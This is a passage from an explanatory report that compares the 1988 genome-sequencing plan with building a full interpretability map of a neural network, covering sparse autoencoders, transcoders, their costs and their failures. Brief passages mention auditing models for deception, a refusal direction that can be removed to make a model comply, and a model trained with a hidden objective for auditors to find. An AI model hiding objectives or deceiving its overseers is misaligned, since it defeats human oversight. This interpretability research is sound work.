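| 1995 | 50 cents (1990 plan) | | | |
| 1998 | 20 to 40 cents (committee, second period) | about 50 cents | 50 million (1993 plan) | about 90 million |
| 2000 | 4 to 8 cents (committee, third period) | | 1 billion (committee) | |
| 2002 | 25 cents (1998 plan, for 2003) | about 9 cents | 500 million (1998 plan, for 2003) | over 1.4 billion |

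The 1988 output figure is the growth of the public databases, which included sequence of varying quality. The other figures are for the genome project's own laboratories.

In 1988 money, the 1998 price of 50 cents was about 36 cents, and the 2002 price of 9 cents was about 6. After inflation, the price had fallen to between a third and a fifth of its 1988 level by 1998, and to between a seventeenth and a thirty-fourth by 2002. The committee's twenty-five-fold improvement arrived roughly two years late, and most of it came after 1998.

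In December 1998, Burris and colleagues wrote that the two committees of 1988 had "underestimated the rate of progress". They were wrong at the time about the price of sequencing, because the first fivefold gain had taken about a decade instead of five years. They had better grounds for the claim in other areas, since laboratories had completed the linkage map at the recommended resolution and the agencies had just brought the finishing date forward.

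The committee wanted laboratories to be able to sequence 1 billion nucleotides a year by 2000, which would have produced the human genome by about 2003, the year the project actually finished. The project's claim to have finished two years early is based on a later schedule. When Watson took over the NIH programme, he declared that the 15-year project would officially start in 1990, which moved the end date to 2005.

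By 2000 laboratories were producing enough raw sequence to yield 1 billion finished nucleotides a year, but people could not finish it nearly that quickly. In June 2000 the public centres were producing more than 1,000 raw nucleotides a second, day and night, or over 30 billion a year. If each finished nucleotide takes about ten raw ones, that was enough for 3 billion finished nucleotides a year. But only about a third of the human genome was finished by early 2001, an average of perhaps 350 million nucleotides a year since October 1998. The centres passed 1 billion finished nucleotides a year around 2002.

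Confusing raw with finished nucleotides can also make Celera look far cheaper than it was. Weitzman's *The Celera paper* reports that the company produced 14.8 billion nucleotides in nine months. Its announced budget was $300 million, or about 2 cents per nucleotide. But these were raw nucleotides, and the company left the finishing to others, so this figure can't be compared with the public project's 50 cents.

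The total cost also stayed within the forecast. The yearly figures Lambright reprints for the two American agencies add up to about $3.4 billion from 1988 to 2002, or about $2.5 billion in 1988 dollars. The committee had asked for almost $3 billion. Only a small part of the money went to sequencing human DNA. Lambright estimates that the public project spent about as much on its draft as Celera spent on its own draft, which would be some $300 million, a tenth of the $3 billion that had stunned the audience at Cold Spring Harbor.

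The agencies spent the money later than the committee had wanted, though. The committee had asked for the full $200 million a year from the third year, but Congress did not provide that much, adjusted for inflation, until 1998. This may be one reason the first fivefold gain took so long.

### What lowered the price

Every laboratory in the project still used Sanger's method of 1977. What changed was the cost of each step.

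The first change was to the dye labels. In the early fluorescent machines, the dye was attached to the short piece of DNA from which each new strand grows, so each sample needed four separate reactions, one for each nucleotide. Jane Rogers, who became head of sequencing at the Sanger Centre, recalled in Inside Precision Medicine that "we were only essentially doing a reaction for one base at a time". Chemists later attached the dyes to the defective nucleotides that stop the strands. Each strand's colour then showed which nucleotide had stopped it, so all four reactions could take place in one tube.

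Laboratories needed a better enzyme to sequence DNA well with dyed, defective nucleotides. The heat-resistant enzymes they wanted to use added normal nucleotides to DNA much more readily than defective ones. Workers had to use large amounts of the expensive dyed kind, and the signals were uneven, so a faint one was easily lost beside a strong one. In 1995 Stanley Tabor and Charles Richardson at Harvard showed that changing one amino acid in the enzyme made it use both kinds about equally well. Because the enzyme survived heating, a machine could repeat the reaction many times on the same DNA, so laboratories could start with much less of it. This made it practical for robots to prepare samples in tiny volumes.

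The gel was the next obstacle. A worker had to pour it between glass plates, wait for it to set and load each sample by hand. Richard Gibbs, who led the centre at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, told the same magazine that some of the old machines ran only 16 samples. The samples travelled side by side through one slab and could drift into each other's lanes, so someone had to check that the computer was following the right lane.

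The machine that Applied Biosystems completed in 1998 replaced the slab with 96 glass tubes, or capillaries, each about as thin as a hair. Each sample had its own tube, so it could not drift into another sample's path. Thin tubes also lose heat quickly, so the machine could use a higher voltage and move the DNA faster. It refilled the tubes and loaded the samples itself, so a worker could leave it running for most of a day.

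By Weitzman's figures, each of Celera's 300 machines produced an average of about 180,000 raw nucleotides a day over the nine months, enough for 18,000 finished nucleotides at ten readings per position. In 1990, according to NIH and DOE, one person with one machine in the most advanced laboratories could produce about 2,000 finished nucleotides a day from prepared DNA. The comparison favors the newer machines because it leaves out the work of finishing, but one person could look after several of them.

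Software removed much of the remaining labour. Philip Green's group at the University of Washington wrote a program called Phred that read the machine's signals and estimated the probability P that each nucleotide was wrong. It expressed this as a quality score:

Q = −10 log₁₀ P

A score of 20 means one chance in 100 of an error, and a score of 40 means one in 10,000, the project's standard for finished sequence. If two readings of the same position agree, each has a score of 20, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is at most 0.01 × 0.01, which is a score of 40. Real errors are not fully independent, because some stretches of DNA are hard to read every time. But laboratories could use the scores to see which positions they could trust and which needed more work, so people no longer had to inspect nearly every nucleotide, as the most careful workers had done in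 1988.

The centres also changed how they worked. They hired scores of technicians to work alongside the doctoral students, who found sequencing tedious. By the autumn of 1999, Waterston's laboratory had 200 people working in shifts, 19 hours a day, which spread the cost of each machine over more sequence. Collins held a telephone conference with the five main centres every Friday. All five released new sequence within a day. Maxson Jones and colleagues trace this practice to the worm researchers, who had used it to check quality and coordinate their work.

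The agencies wrote in 1998 that these improvements had been incremental and had not yet changed the basic method. Of the alternatives they had listed in 1990, only capillaries, the closest to the existing technology, had made a large difference by 2003. Commercial machines based on different principles arrived from 2005 onwards, too late to help sequence the first human genome, and made sequencing thousands of times cheaper.

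### Grants, companies and production

The committee had expected grants and pilot projects to make sequencing cheaper, while Gilbert had expected organised production to do so. There is some evidence for both, and some that the companies that made the instruments also reduced costs, a possibility neither the committee nor Gilbert had said much about.

Most of the inventions came from research laboratories, and the committee was right that small groups would go on producing the new methods. Hood's group in California built the first fluorescent machine, Tabor and Richardson improved the enzyme, and Green wrote the software. Richard Mathies at Berkeley showed in 1992 that one instrument could scan many capillaries at once. Norman Dovichi in Canada and Hideki Kambara at the Japanese company Hitachi developed the kind of detector that Applied Biosystems used.

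But it took much more development to turn an idea that worked in a university laboratory into a machine that could run all day and be built by the hundred. Applied Biosystems paid for that development because it expected to sell many machines, and by 1998 there were production centres large enough to buy them at about $300,000 each. Tony White, the head of Applied Biosystems' parent company, said of Celera's announcement, "we set off an arms race and we were in the arms business." Large-scale sequencing therefore helped to lower the price of sequencing even when the improvement came from a manufacturer, because the centres were the market for its machines.

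It is harder to say how much the centres learned from production itself. The price was $2 to $5 in 1990 and 50 cents in 1998, and most of that fall came before capillary machines and factory-scale work on human DNA. Better chemistry, slab-gel machines and software, along with practice on the worm and yeast, account for it. The later fall from 50 cents to 9 cents coincided with both the new machines and the large increase in scale.

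A rough calculation can separate the savings due to experience from the rest. By October 1998 the project's laboratories had finished 291 million nucleotides from all organisms, and by late 2002 about 3 billion, which is 3.4 doublings. In aircraft factories, the classic example of learning by doing, labour per aeroplane fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of output. At that rate, experience alone would have reduced the price from 50 cents to about 24. New machines and other improvements would have to explain the remaining fall to 9 cents. Because the 20 percent figure comes from another industry, the calculation shows only that experience could plausibly account for a large part of the later savings, though probably not all.

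Gilbert's own pilot shows that early production can yield less than expected. In 1995 he and his colleagues, using a new technique, published an analysis of 214,000 of the roughly 800,000 nucleotides in his bacterium's genome. That same year Venter's group, using commercial machines and better software, published the complete sequence of a much larger bacterial genome.

### Whether the wait should have ended sooner

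The evidence is strongly against starting large-scale sequencing in 1988. In 1990, finished sequence still cost more than the committee had assumed, and much of the later improvement came from enzymes, dyes and capillaries that people running a production line would probably not have invented. The evidence is much more evenly balanced on starting in 1995, as Waterston and Sulston wanted.

Sequencing a third of the human genome, 1 billion nucleotides, between 1996 and 1998 would have cost $500 million at 50 cents per nucleotide, three-fifths of what the two American agencies spent on the genome in those years. At the 2002 price, it would have cost $90 million. To find the $500 million, Collins would have had to severely cut spending on the maps, the other organisms and the technology grants, or persuade Congress to pay more while it was trying to reduce the deficit. He also did not yet know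 whether the methods that worked on the worm would work on the repeated sequences in human DNA.

The advocates of an early start had good answers. They proposed a less accurate sequence, which would have cost less than a finished one, and their own laboratories were among the most efficient. They could have switched to capillary machines in 1999, as everyone else did, and larger orders might have brought those machines to market earlier. Anyone looking for a disease gene in 1998 could have used a third of the genome instead of 6 percent.

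Their best argument was about accuracy. In 1998 Collins decided that a draft with gaps and errors was worth having while the centres worked on the finished version, and geneticists began using it immediately. The new machines made that draft cheaper, but it would also have been useful in 1996. The project could have kept its 50-cent limit for finished sequence and still started earlier on a cheaper draft of the regions biologists most wanted, much as Gilbert had suggested in 1985.

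The committee had expected an advisory board of experts to say when the technology was ready, but nobody ever formally did. The agencies had promised in 1990 to assess the price after five years, but by then they had already revised their plan and were focusing on capacity. The Wellcome Trust made the decision to begin for Britain, and Collins, with his advisers' approval, made it for the United States. By 1998 they had good evidence: the worm's sequence was almost complete, the pilots had shown what human sequence cost, and a much better machine was about to go on sale. Waterston and Sulston were right in 1994 that the methods were good enough to begin, though they had only a small part of the worm's sequence as evidence.

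## What a map and a complete description of a neural network would be

The American agencies could set a price of 50 cents a nucleotide because biologists agreed on what a nucleotide was and roughly how many the genome contained. Nobody can price a complete description of a neural network that way, because researchers disagree about what its parts are and don't know how many it has.

People have compared interpretability with the Human Genome Project before, but only loosely. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Roelof Botha suggested the parallel to Eric Ho, who runs the interpretability company Goodfire. Botha was thinking of biologists who first read DNA and now edit it. Ho replied, "We think about that analogy a lot." Researchers more often compare their work to the study of the brain. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), some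 leaders of the field have called interpretability the neuroscience of artificial neural networks. The comparison with the 1988 plan is this report's own, and its terms need exact definitions before anyone can draw conclusions from it.

### Activations and directions

Most of today's chatbots run on a kind of neural network called a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of d numbers, where d is the network's width. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer calculates an update and adds it to the list. One part of a layer, attention, brings in information from other tokens. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's numbers separately. Researchers call the running list the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, its value at any depth is the sum of the starting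 list and every update so far.

The neuron, a single activation inside an MLP, is the obvious candidate for a part. A researcher can find out what a neuron does by collecting the passages of text that give it a high value. Sometimes the passages share a theme, but often they fall into several unrelated groups.

Researchers therefore look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern φ across all d numbers. Suppose the network marks French text by adding some amount of φ to the activations h. A researcher can then measure how strongly it has done so by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives the projection φᵀh. If every feature works like this, the activations are approximately a weighted sum of directions:

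h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each α is the strength of one feature on the current input.

### Superposition

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, a network with two activations could represent three features in directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

If only feature 2 is present, with strength 2, the activations are (−1, 1.73). The projections onto the three directions are −1, 2 and −1, so ignoring the negative values gives the right answer. If features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 2, the projections are 1, 1 and −2. Only the right features have positive projections, but at half their true strength. If all three features are present equally, they cancel and the activations are zero. The network can therefore use this scheme only if few features are present at once.

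A wide network has much more room for features. In 8,192 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, and the projection of one onto the other is typically about 1/√8,192, or 0.011. If k other features of equal strength are active in d dimensions, their random interference adds up to about √(k/d). With 100 active features the interference is 0.11, which a network could tolerate, but with 8,192 it is 1, as large as the signal.

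Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call superposition a hypothesis and not an established fact about large language models in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the fullest recent survey. They are more cautious than Ho, who told Sequoia that researchers had mostly resolved superposition, and than Sawant and Krejčí (2026), who describe it in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* as something models frequently do. The hypothesis predicts neurons that respond to unrelated things, but Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can also arise in a network with enough neurons for all its features. The success of methods designed for superposition isn't proof of it either, because they can find understandable features in a network without it.

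Most genes have a stretch of DNA largely to themselves, so a map can give their position and a laboratory can cut them out. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a network's features share the same numbers, and a researcher has to separate them mathematically.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is the best-known tool for this. A researcher chooses one place in the network, such as the residual stream after a particular layer, runs a large amount of text through the network, and collects the activations h at that place. The autoencoder then learns a dictionary of n directions, where n is larger than d.

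The encoder turns each h into a code z with n entries:

z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in)

Each row of W_in is a pattern of d weights. The encoder multiplies this pattern by h, adds a constant from b_in, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative (the ReLU). After training, nearly all entries of z are zero for any given token, so the code is called sparse.

The decoder tries to rebuild the activations from the code:

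ĥ = W_out z + b_out

Each column of W_out is a direction in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each column by the matching entry of z and adds the results, so entries that are zero contribute nothing.

Training adjusts all these weights to make the loss as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The squared difference is the reconstruction error. The sum penalises the autoencoder for using many entries at high values, and the researcher sets the weight of this penalty with λ. Counting the active entries would be a more direct penalty, but the count does not change when an entry gets slightly smaller, so it would not indicate which way to adjust the entry during training. Researchers also fix the length of each dictionary direction at 1. Otherwise training could shrink every entry and lengthen every direction to match, which would lower the penalty without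 making the code sparser.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder consistently underestimate features. If a single feature of strength a is present, the loss for an estimate z is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. A top-k autoencoder avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries for each token. Barez and colleagues report that k is commonly between 32 and 150.

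Training doesn't name the directions it produces, so a person or a language model reads the passages that activate each one most strongly and proposes a description. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and described the result as "a rough conceptual map".

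### From features to their connections

A dictionary for one layer lists what the activations contain, but doesn't show how the network produced them. For that, researchers use a transcoder, which has the same design but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. Each entry describes a small piece of the calculation by pairing an input pattern with the direction it adds to the output.

In a cross-layer transcoder, an entry at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. A researcher can replace all the MLPs with these entries, run a prompt, and trace which entries led to the next token, producing an attribution graph. To make the tracing possible, the researcher copies the attention patterns from the original network's run and adds a correction wherever the transcoder's output was wrong. Because the attention patterns are copied, the graph doesn't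 explain why the network attended to one word and not another. It also usually covers only one token of one answer.

A tool that takes fewer resources is the probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from the activations. The researcher must choose the property in advance and have labelled examples of it. Sawant and Krejčí liken probes to thermometers inserted into the layers. A probe can show that a layer contains information about, say, grammatical structure, but not that the network uses that information.

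### Counterparts of the maps and the sequence

The closest matches to the genome project are these:

| Human genome | Neural network | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Linkage map | Probes | A probe finds only what someone thought to look for |
| Clone collection with gaps | Partial feature dictionaries | A clone contains the actual DNA, while a dictionary entry is an estimate |
| cDNA from one tissue | Attribution graph for one prompt | Tissues are few, but possible prompts are practically unlimited |
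| Complete sequence | All the parts and their interactions | Nobody knows how many parts there are |
| Nucleotide | None agreed | |

Probes resemble linkage mapping because both use a correlation to locate something. A geneticist in 1983 could say that the Huntington's gene was on chromosome 4 without knowing what the gene did, and a researcher with a probe can say which layers carry information about a sentence's grammar. A partial dictionary is useful in the way an ordered clone collection was, because it gives researchers candidates to test for each new question. An attribution graph includes only the parts of the network that were active on one prompt, so it is more like cDNA, which biologists make from the genes that are active in a particular tissue.

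The counterpart of a genome's sequence is a full list of a network's parts and connections that accounts for what the network does on any input. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the goal as decomposing an entire network into "a hierarchy of understandable features and circuits", where a circuit is a set of connected features that carry out a task.

A reasonable objection to this comparison is that the weights are the sequence, and anyone with a copy of the network already has them. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* emphasizes this access, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) adds that researchers can measure every activation exactly and run any experiment they like, which no biologist can do with a brain. On this view, interpretability began where the genome project ended in 2003, with the whole sequence available and most of its meaning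 unknown, so a plan for obtaining the sequence is irrelevant.

The objection is right that a description of a network's features is closer to a catalogue of genes and their functions than to a string of letters. But the genome committee argued for waiting because sequencing was a large, repetitive job whose cost depended on the method, and building a full dictionary of features is the same kind of job. The comparison can therefore help with questions of cost and timing, though it doesn't imply that features are like nucleotides.

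How complete a description has to be depends on its use. In the comments on *Sparsify*, a research agenda on the Alignment Forum, one participant guessed that auditing a network for deception might require explaining only 0.0001 percent of it, while other uses might require explaining almost all of it. But the auditor would first have to find the right 0.0001 percent. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30 percent of a network's computation and finds no sign of deception, though the relevant part could be in the other 70 percent.

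### The missing unit

Biologists in 1988 knew that DNA had four kinds of nucleotide, and chemists could isolate and identify each one. If two laboratories sequenced the same clone and got different results, at least one had made a mistake. Because the genome's length was roughly known, anyone could calculate in October 1998 that 6 percent of it was finished.

Interpretability researchers have not agreed on a fundamental unit. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) gives that role to the feature, which it formally defines as a direction in activation space. Barez and colleagues deliberately leave the feature's mathematical form open. They count any geometric structure in the activations, including a curved surface, if it predicts a concept and affects how the network expresses it. The concept may be one people have no word for. Some researchers doubt that features exist as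 separate objects and think they may be by-products of how circuits operate. Others want to split the weights instead of the activations, an approach known as parameter decomposition.

Even if everyone agreed to describe a network in terms of directions, they would still have to choose which directions to use. In the two-dimensional example, features 1 and 2 together, each with strength 2, give the activations (1, 1.73). If the dictionary has a fourth direction, (0.5, 0.87), that entry alone can produce the same activations with strength 2, which reduces the sparsity penalty from 4λ to 2λ. If the two features often occur together, training therefore favours a separate entry for the combination. For example, if the features are "red" and "triangle", the dictionary might gain an entry for "red triangle" even though the network treats colour and shape separately.

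Larger dictionaries make this more common. An entry that responds to the word "bank" in a small dictionary may become separate entries for investment banks and river banks in a larger one. This splitting may be an improvement, but it has no obvious end, whereas an A in a DNA sequence never turns out to be two smaller letters. A specific entry can also take over part of a general one. Barez and colleagues describe an entry for words starting with S that doesn't respond to "short" because a separate entry for "short" responds instead.

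Mathematicians study this problem under the name of identifiability. Suppose the activations really do come from a true dictionary D* and a sparse code z*, plus some noise ε:

h = D*z* + ε

The dictionary is identifiable if training is guaranteed to recover D*, apart from the order and scale of its entries. Theorists have proved this for dictionaries whose directions are close enough to perpendicular. When many directions are similar, different combinations can produce the same activations. Barez and colleagues think this is probably unavoidable in large language models, because so many of their features are related. In practice, two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights often share fewer than half their features.

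A single concept may also have several representations. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a direction that researchers can add to make a language model refuse requests, or remove to make it comply. This shows that the direction affects refusal, but the model could also represent refusal in other layers or other forms.

The problem also arises with small networks. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues published an account of the algorithm that small networks had learned when trained on group operations, a family of simple mathematical tasks. A second team argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third team found both accounts incomplete and replaced them with a broader explanation. Each account fitted much of the evidence, but the researchers had no reference to check them against.

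Researchers who cannot count a network's features need another way to measure progress. Ho suggested measuring the share of the network that they can reconstruct from extracted features, which the field can try to raise each year. However, an autoencoder could reconstruct the activations well from features that the network does not use.

### The price of a full dictionary

In May 2024, Anthropic's researchers published millions of features and wrote that these were only a fraction of what the model contained. They could not estimate the total or say "how we'd know we got all of them", according to Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024). They added that finding every feature might take more computing power than training the model had taken.

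More recent figures are for smaller models and for dictionaries that don't capture every feature. Barez and colleagues estimate that training a set of cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with about 9 billion weights, would take roughly 3,844 hours on an H100, a common AI chip, running at half its maximum speed. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is about $11,500. Google trained the model on 8 trillion tokens, so the transcoders would take less than 2 percent as much computing as the model did.

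The cost of cross-layer transcoders rises quickly with the size of the model. Each of the L layers needs an encoder, and each pair of an earlier and a later layer needs its own decoder, as does each layer by itself. If every layer has e × d entries, the number of weights is

N = ½ e d² (L² + 3L)

For a network with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and e = 32, this comes to 7.1 trillion weights, which take up 14 terabytes at two bytes each. Barez and colleagues call the method intractable for frontier models. It is intractable for a university, but may not be for a company that can afford to train such a model.

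We can estimate the computation needed for a more complete description by considering a network with 70 billion weights, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, trained on 15 trillion tokens. These are about the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024. Training takes about 6 operations per weight per token: 2 to calculate the output and 4 to work out how to adjust the weights.

- Pretraining the network: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
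- Weights in an autoencoder with 100 million entries: 2 × 8,192 × 100 million = 1.64 trillion
- Training that autoencoder on 10 billion tokens: 6 × 1.64 trillion × 10 billion = 9.8 × 10²² operations

One layer therefore takes about 1.6 percent as much compute as pretraining, and all 80 layers take about 125 percent. This agrees with Anthropic's warning, but only because of the assumed 100 million entries per layer. With 10 million, the total would be 12.5 percent. Cross-layer transcoders with 100 million entries per layer would take about 26 times as much compute as pretraining.

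Sparse computation reduces the compute needed. If only 100 of the 100 million entries are active for a token, the decoder needs only those 100 directions, and training has to adjust only the weights for those entries. The encoder must still compare the activations with all 100 million patterns to determine which entries are active. That comparison is one-sixth of the original work, so the compute for 80 layers falls from 125 to about 21 percent of pretraining compute. It could fall further if the encoder did not have to check every pattern. For example, if the dictionary were sorted into 10,000 groups of 10,000, the encoder could pick the ten most promising groups and search only those, which would take about 110,000 comparisons instead of 100 million. However, it could miss active entries in the groups it skipped.

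Rare features further increase the compute needed. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about ten times in the training text, probably too seldom for the autoencoder to learn it. If learning it takes 1,000 examples, the autoencoders need a trillion tokens, and their training compute rises from 21 percent of pretraining compute to 21 times as much as pretraining. A word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the thousandth most common word is about ten times as frequent as the ten-thousandth. If features follow the same pattern, a dictionary with ten times as many entries also needs ten times as much text, and so a hundred times as much compute. The committee expected a similar pattern in mapping clones, with the last 10 to 15 percent costing as much as all the rest.

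Some of the money would also be wasted. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 percent of the entries are rarely or never active, and others duplicate each other, so 100 million entries would yield fewer than 100 million features.

Someone would then have to describe the 8 billion entries in the 80 dictionaries. At a minute each, people would need about 67,000 worker-years, more than twice the 30,000 that Gilbert estimated for sequencing the genome. If a language model of the same size did the work and read 2,000 tokens of examples for each entry, it would read 16 trillion tokens and use about 36 percent as much computing as pretraining. Many of the descriptions would repeat one another, because the residual stream carries the same features from layer to layer. A crosscoder, which learns a single set of entries for many layers at once, could cut the number of entries to 100 million, though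 training it would take about as much computing as training the 80 separate autoencoders.

The finished description would be far larger than the network. The 80 autoencoders have 131 trillion weights, almost 1,900 times as many as the network they describe, and the description would also have to list how the features interact. A commenter on *Sparsify* pointed out that a sparse description can still be large in absolute terms. It helps a person because only a few entries matter at a time.

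A genome project pays for its reference sequence only once, because people's DNA is similar enough for one sequence to serve everybody. Neural networks may not be so alike. Barez and colleagues find good evidence that different models arrive at similar algorithms, but weaker evidence that they represent things in the same way. If models represent things differently, a company would have to pay for a new dictionary with each new model, and might replace the model before the dictionary was finished.

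## How well present methods decompose a neural network

A full dictionary of a large network's features would be worth funding only if it were accurate. Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders more than any other decomposition method, and the results since 2025 are weaker than the early ones. Two newer approaches, splitting the weights and training networks with very few connections, avoid some of the autoencoders' problems but have so far worked only on small models.

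### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The activations ĥ that a sparse autoencoder rebuilds never match the original activations h exactly. Researchers usually report the explained variance:

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

Here E is the average over many tokens. The score is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an autoencoder that does no better than always guessing the average activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured a score of 0.85 for a leading design that used 160 entries per token on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The autoencoder therefore failed to reproduce about 15 percent of the variation in the activations.

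A researcher can test how much the missing part matters by putting the rebuilt activations back into the network and measuring how much worse it predicts text. OpenAI did this with a dictionary of 16 million entries for one layer of GPT-4. The altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after about 10 percent of its training, according to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026). This measure makes the damage look large because small gains in accuracy take a lot of computing late in training. But a complete description would have to cover every layer, not just one.

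Newer dictionary designs have improved the entries but have not explained the reconstruction error. The Alignment Forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* suggests that this error might be irreducible. Anyone tracing a calculation through a dictionary has to treat the error as a block of unknown content.

An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations well and still miss many of the features in them. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with a dictionary of 3,200 entries, and searched the dictionaries for the original directions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost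 all common ones, and the fourth, the top-k autoencoder, recovered 43 percent.

The autoencoder could score high while recovering few features because common features account for most of the activity. Feature frequencies in this simulation were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, so the most common 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of all occurrences. An autoencoder that learns only those can rebuild much of the data while missing nine out of ten features.

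The simulation is harder than a real network in one way, because random interference between features, √(k/d), is about 0.45 here but only 0.26 for 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. Still, the top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of the features when all were equally common. BatchTopK, a popular variant that lets the number of entries vary from token to token, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features.

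### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues concluded in 2025 that sparse autoencoders do not find a standard set of units. If features were natural units, a larger dictionary would contain every entry in a smaller one and add the ones it lacked. The researchers tested this by moving entries from a large dictionary into a small one. Some entries improved the reconstruction, so the small dictionary had been incomplete. Others made it worse because they overlapped with existing entries and could only replace them. The researchers also trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary, and it split many of them into parts. An entry for Einstein, for example, was split into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people.

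Transcoders have the same problem. Bushnaq and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 entries for the same small language model, and nearly all the entries were in use at both sizes. When they checked the entries' directions, they found that the larger dictionaries mostly split features that were already in the smaller ones. Researchers therefore cannot enlarge a dictionary until some entries go unused and conclude that they have found all the features.

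Feature absorption, in which a specific entry takes over some of the cases of a general one, is also widespread. Chanin and colleagues tested for it using features for the first letter of a word and found it in every autoencoder they tried. Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not remove it. An auditor who relied on the general entry would miss the cases that the specific entry had taken over, without any warning.

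Even dictionaries of the same size can contain mostly different features. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 131,072 entries each on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that the two shared about 30 percent of their features. Each dictionary may contain a different selection of real features, but in that case neither is close to complete.

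### Random networks and random dictionaries

As a control, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing for the method to find. A language model described the autoencoders' entries and used the descriptions to predict where each entry would be active. Its predictions scored about as well as they did for trained networks, in models of several sizes.

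Even a random network gives similar activations to similar inputs, so an entry that responds to one word will have a clear description whether or not the network does anything with that word. The descriptions may be accurate, but they partly describe the text rather than the network.

Korznikov and colleagues instead randomised parts of the autoencoder and trained it on real networks. In one version they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder's patterns. In a third, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. This last version did almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder:

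| Test | Ordinary | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damaging than they look, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a rotation of 37 degrees. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature. A rotation of 37 degrees can raise that to about 0.6, so the dictionary could still learn a lot. When the directions were fixed, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. Concept detection hardly suffered, probably because almost any concept will match some of the 73,728 entries by chance. Korznikov and colleagues rightly present their work as a criticism of the tests rather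 than a verdict on autoencoders.

### Comparisons with simpler tools

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training examples. A simple probe on the raw activations was almost perfect. Probes limited to a few autoencoder entries did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests, and training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

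Other comparisons that year had similar results. Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on 113 classification datasets, including cases with few examples or wrong labels, where a good dictionary should help most, and found that autoencoders gave no consistent advantage. Wu and colleagues compared ways of steering a model's output towards a chosen concept and found that asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than adjusting autoencoder entries.

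These tests show that a dictionary is a poor substitute for a probe when the researcher already knows what to look for and has labelled examples. They are weaker evidence of how well a dictionary finds things nobody thought to look for, which is the main reason to want one. Anthropic tried such a search in 2025 by training a model with a hidden objective and asking four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, partly by using a sparse autoencoder. They could also search the training data directly, so the exercise does not show how much the autoencoder contributed.

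### Are the newer designs better?

Researchers have proposed many improvements. Matryoshka autoencoders train the first part of the dictionary to work on its own, which reduces absorption by letting general features keep their own entries. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) cites work by Jedryszek and Crook, who penalised large weights during training and found that more features reappeared across different random starts.

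It is hard to tell which improvements to autoencoders are real. In the simulation by Korznikov and colleagues, Matryoshka and BatchTopK autoencoders recovered fewer features than the older top-k design. But *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) describes a weakness in top-k autoencoders. If the autoencoder keeps 50 entries per token, a feature ranked 49th in one sentence may be ranked 52nd in a paraphrase and disappear. These failures are most common among rare features, and reliability can get worse while reconstruction improves.

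The standard tests are also unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the test suite most researchers use. Two of its main tests remove the entries linked to one concept and check whether a probe for that concept becomes less accurate or a bias disappears. At some settings, both scores fell as the autoencoder received more training, so an untrained one would have scored higher.

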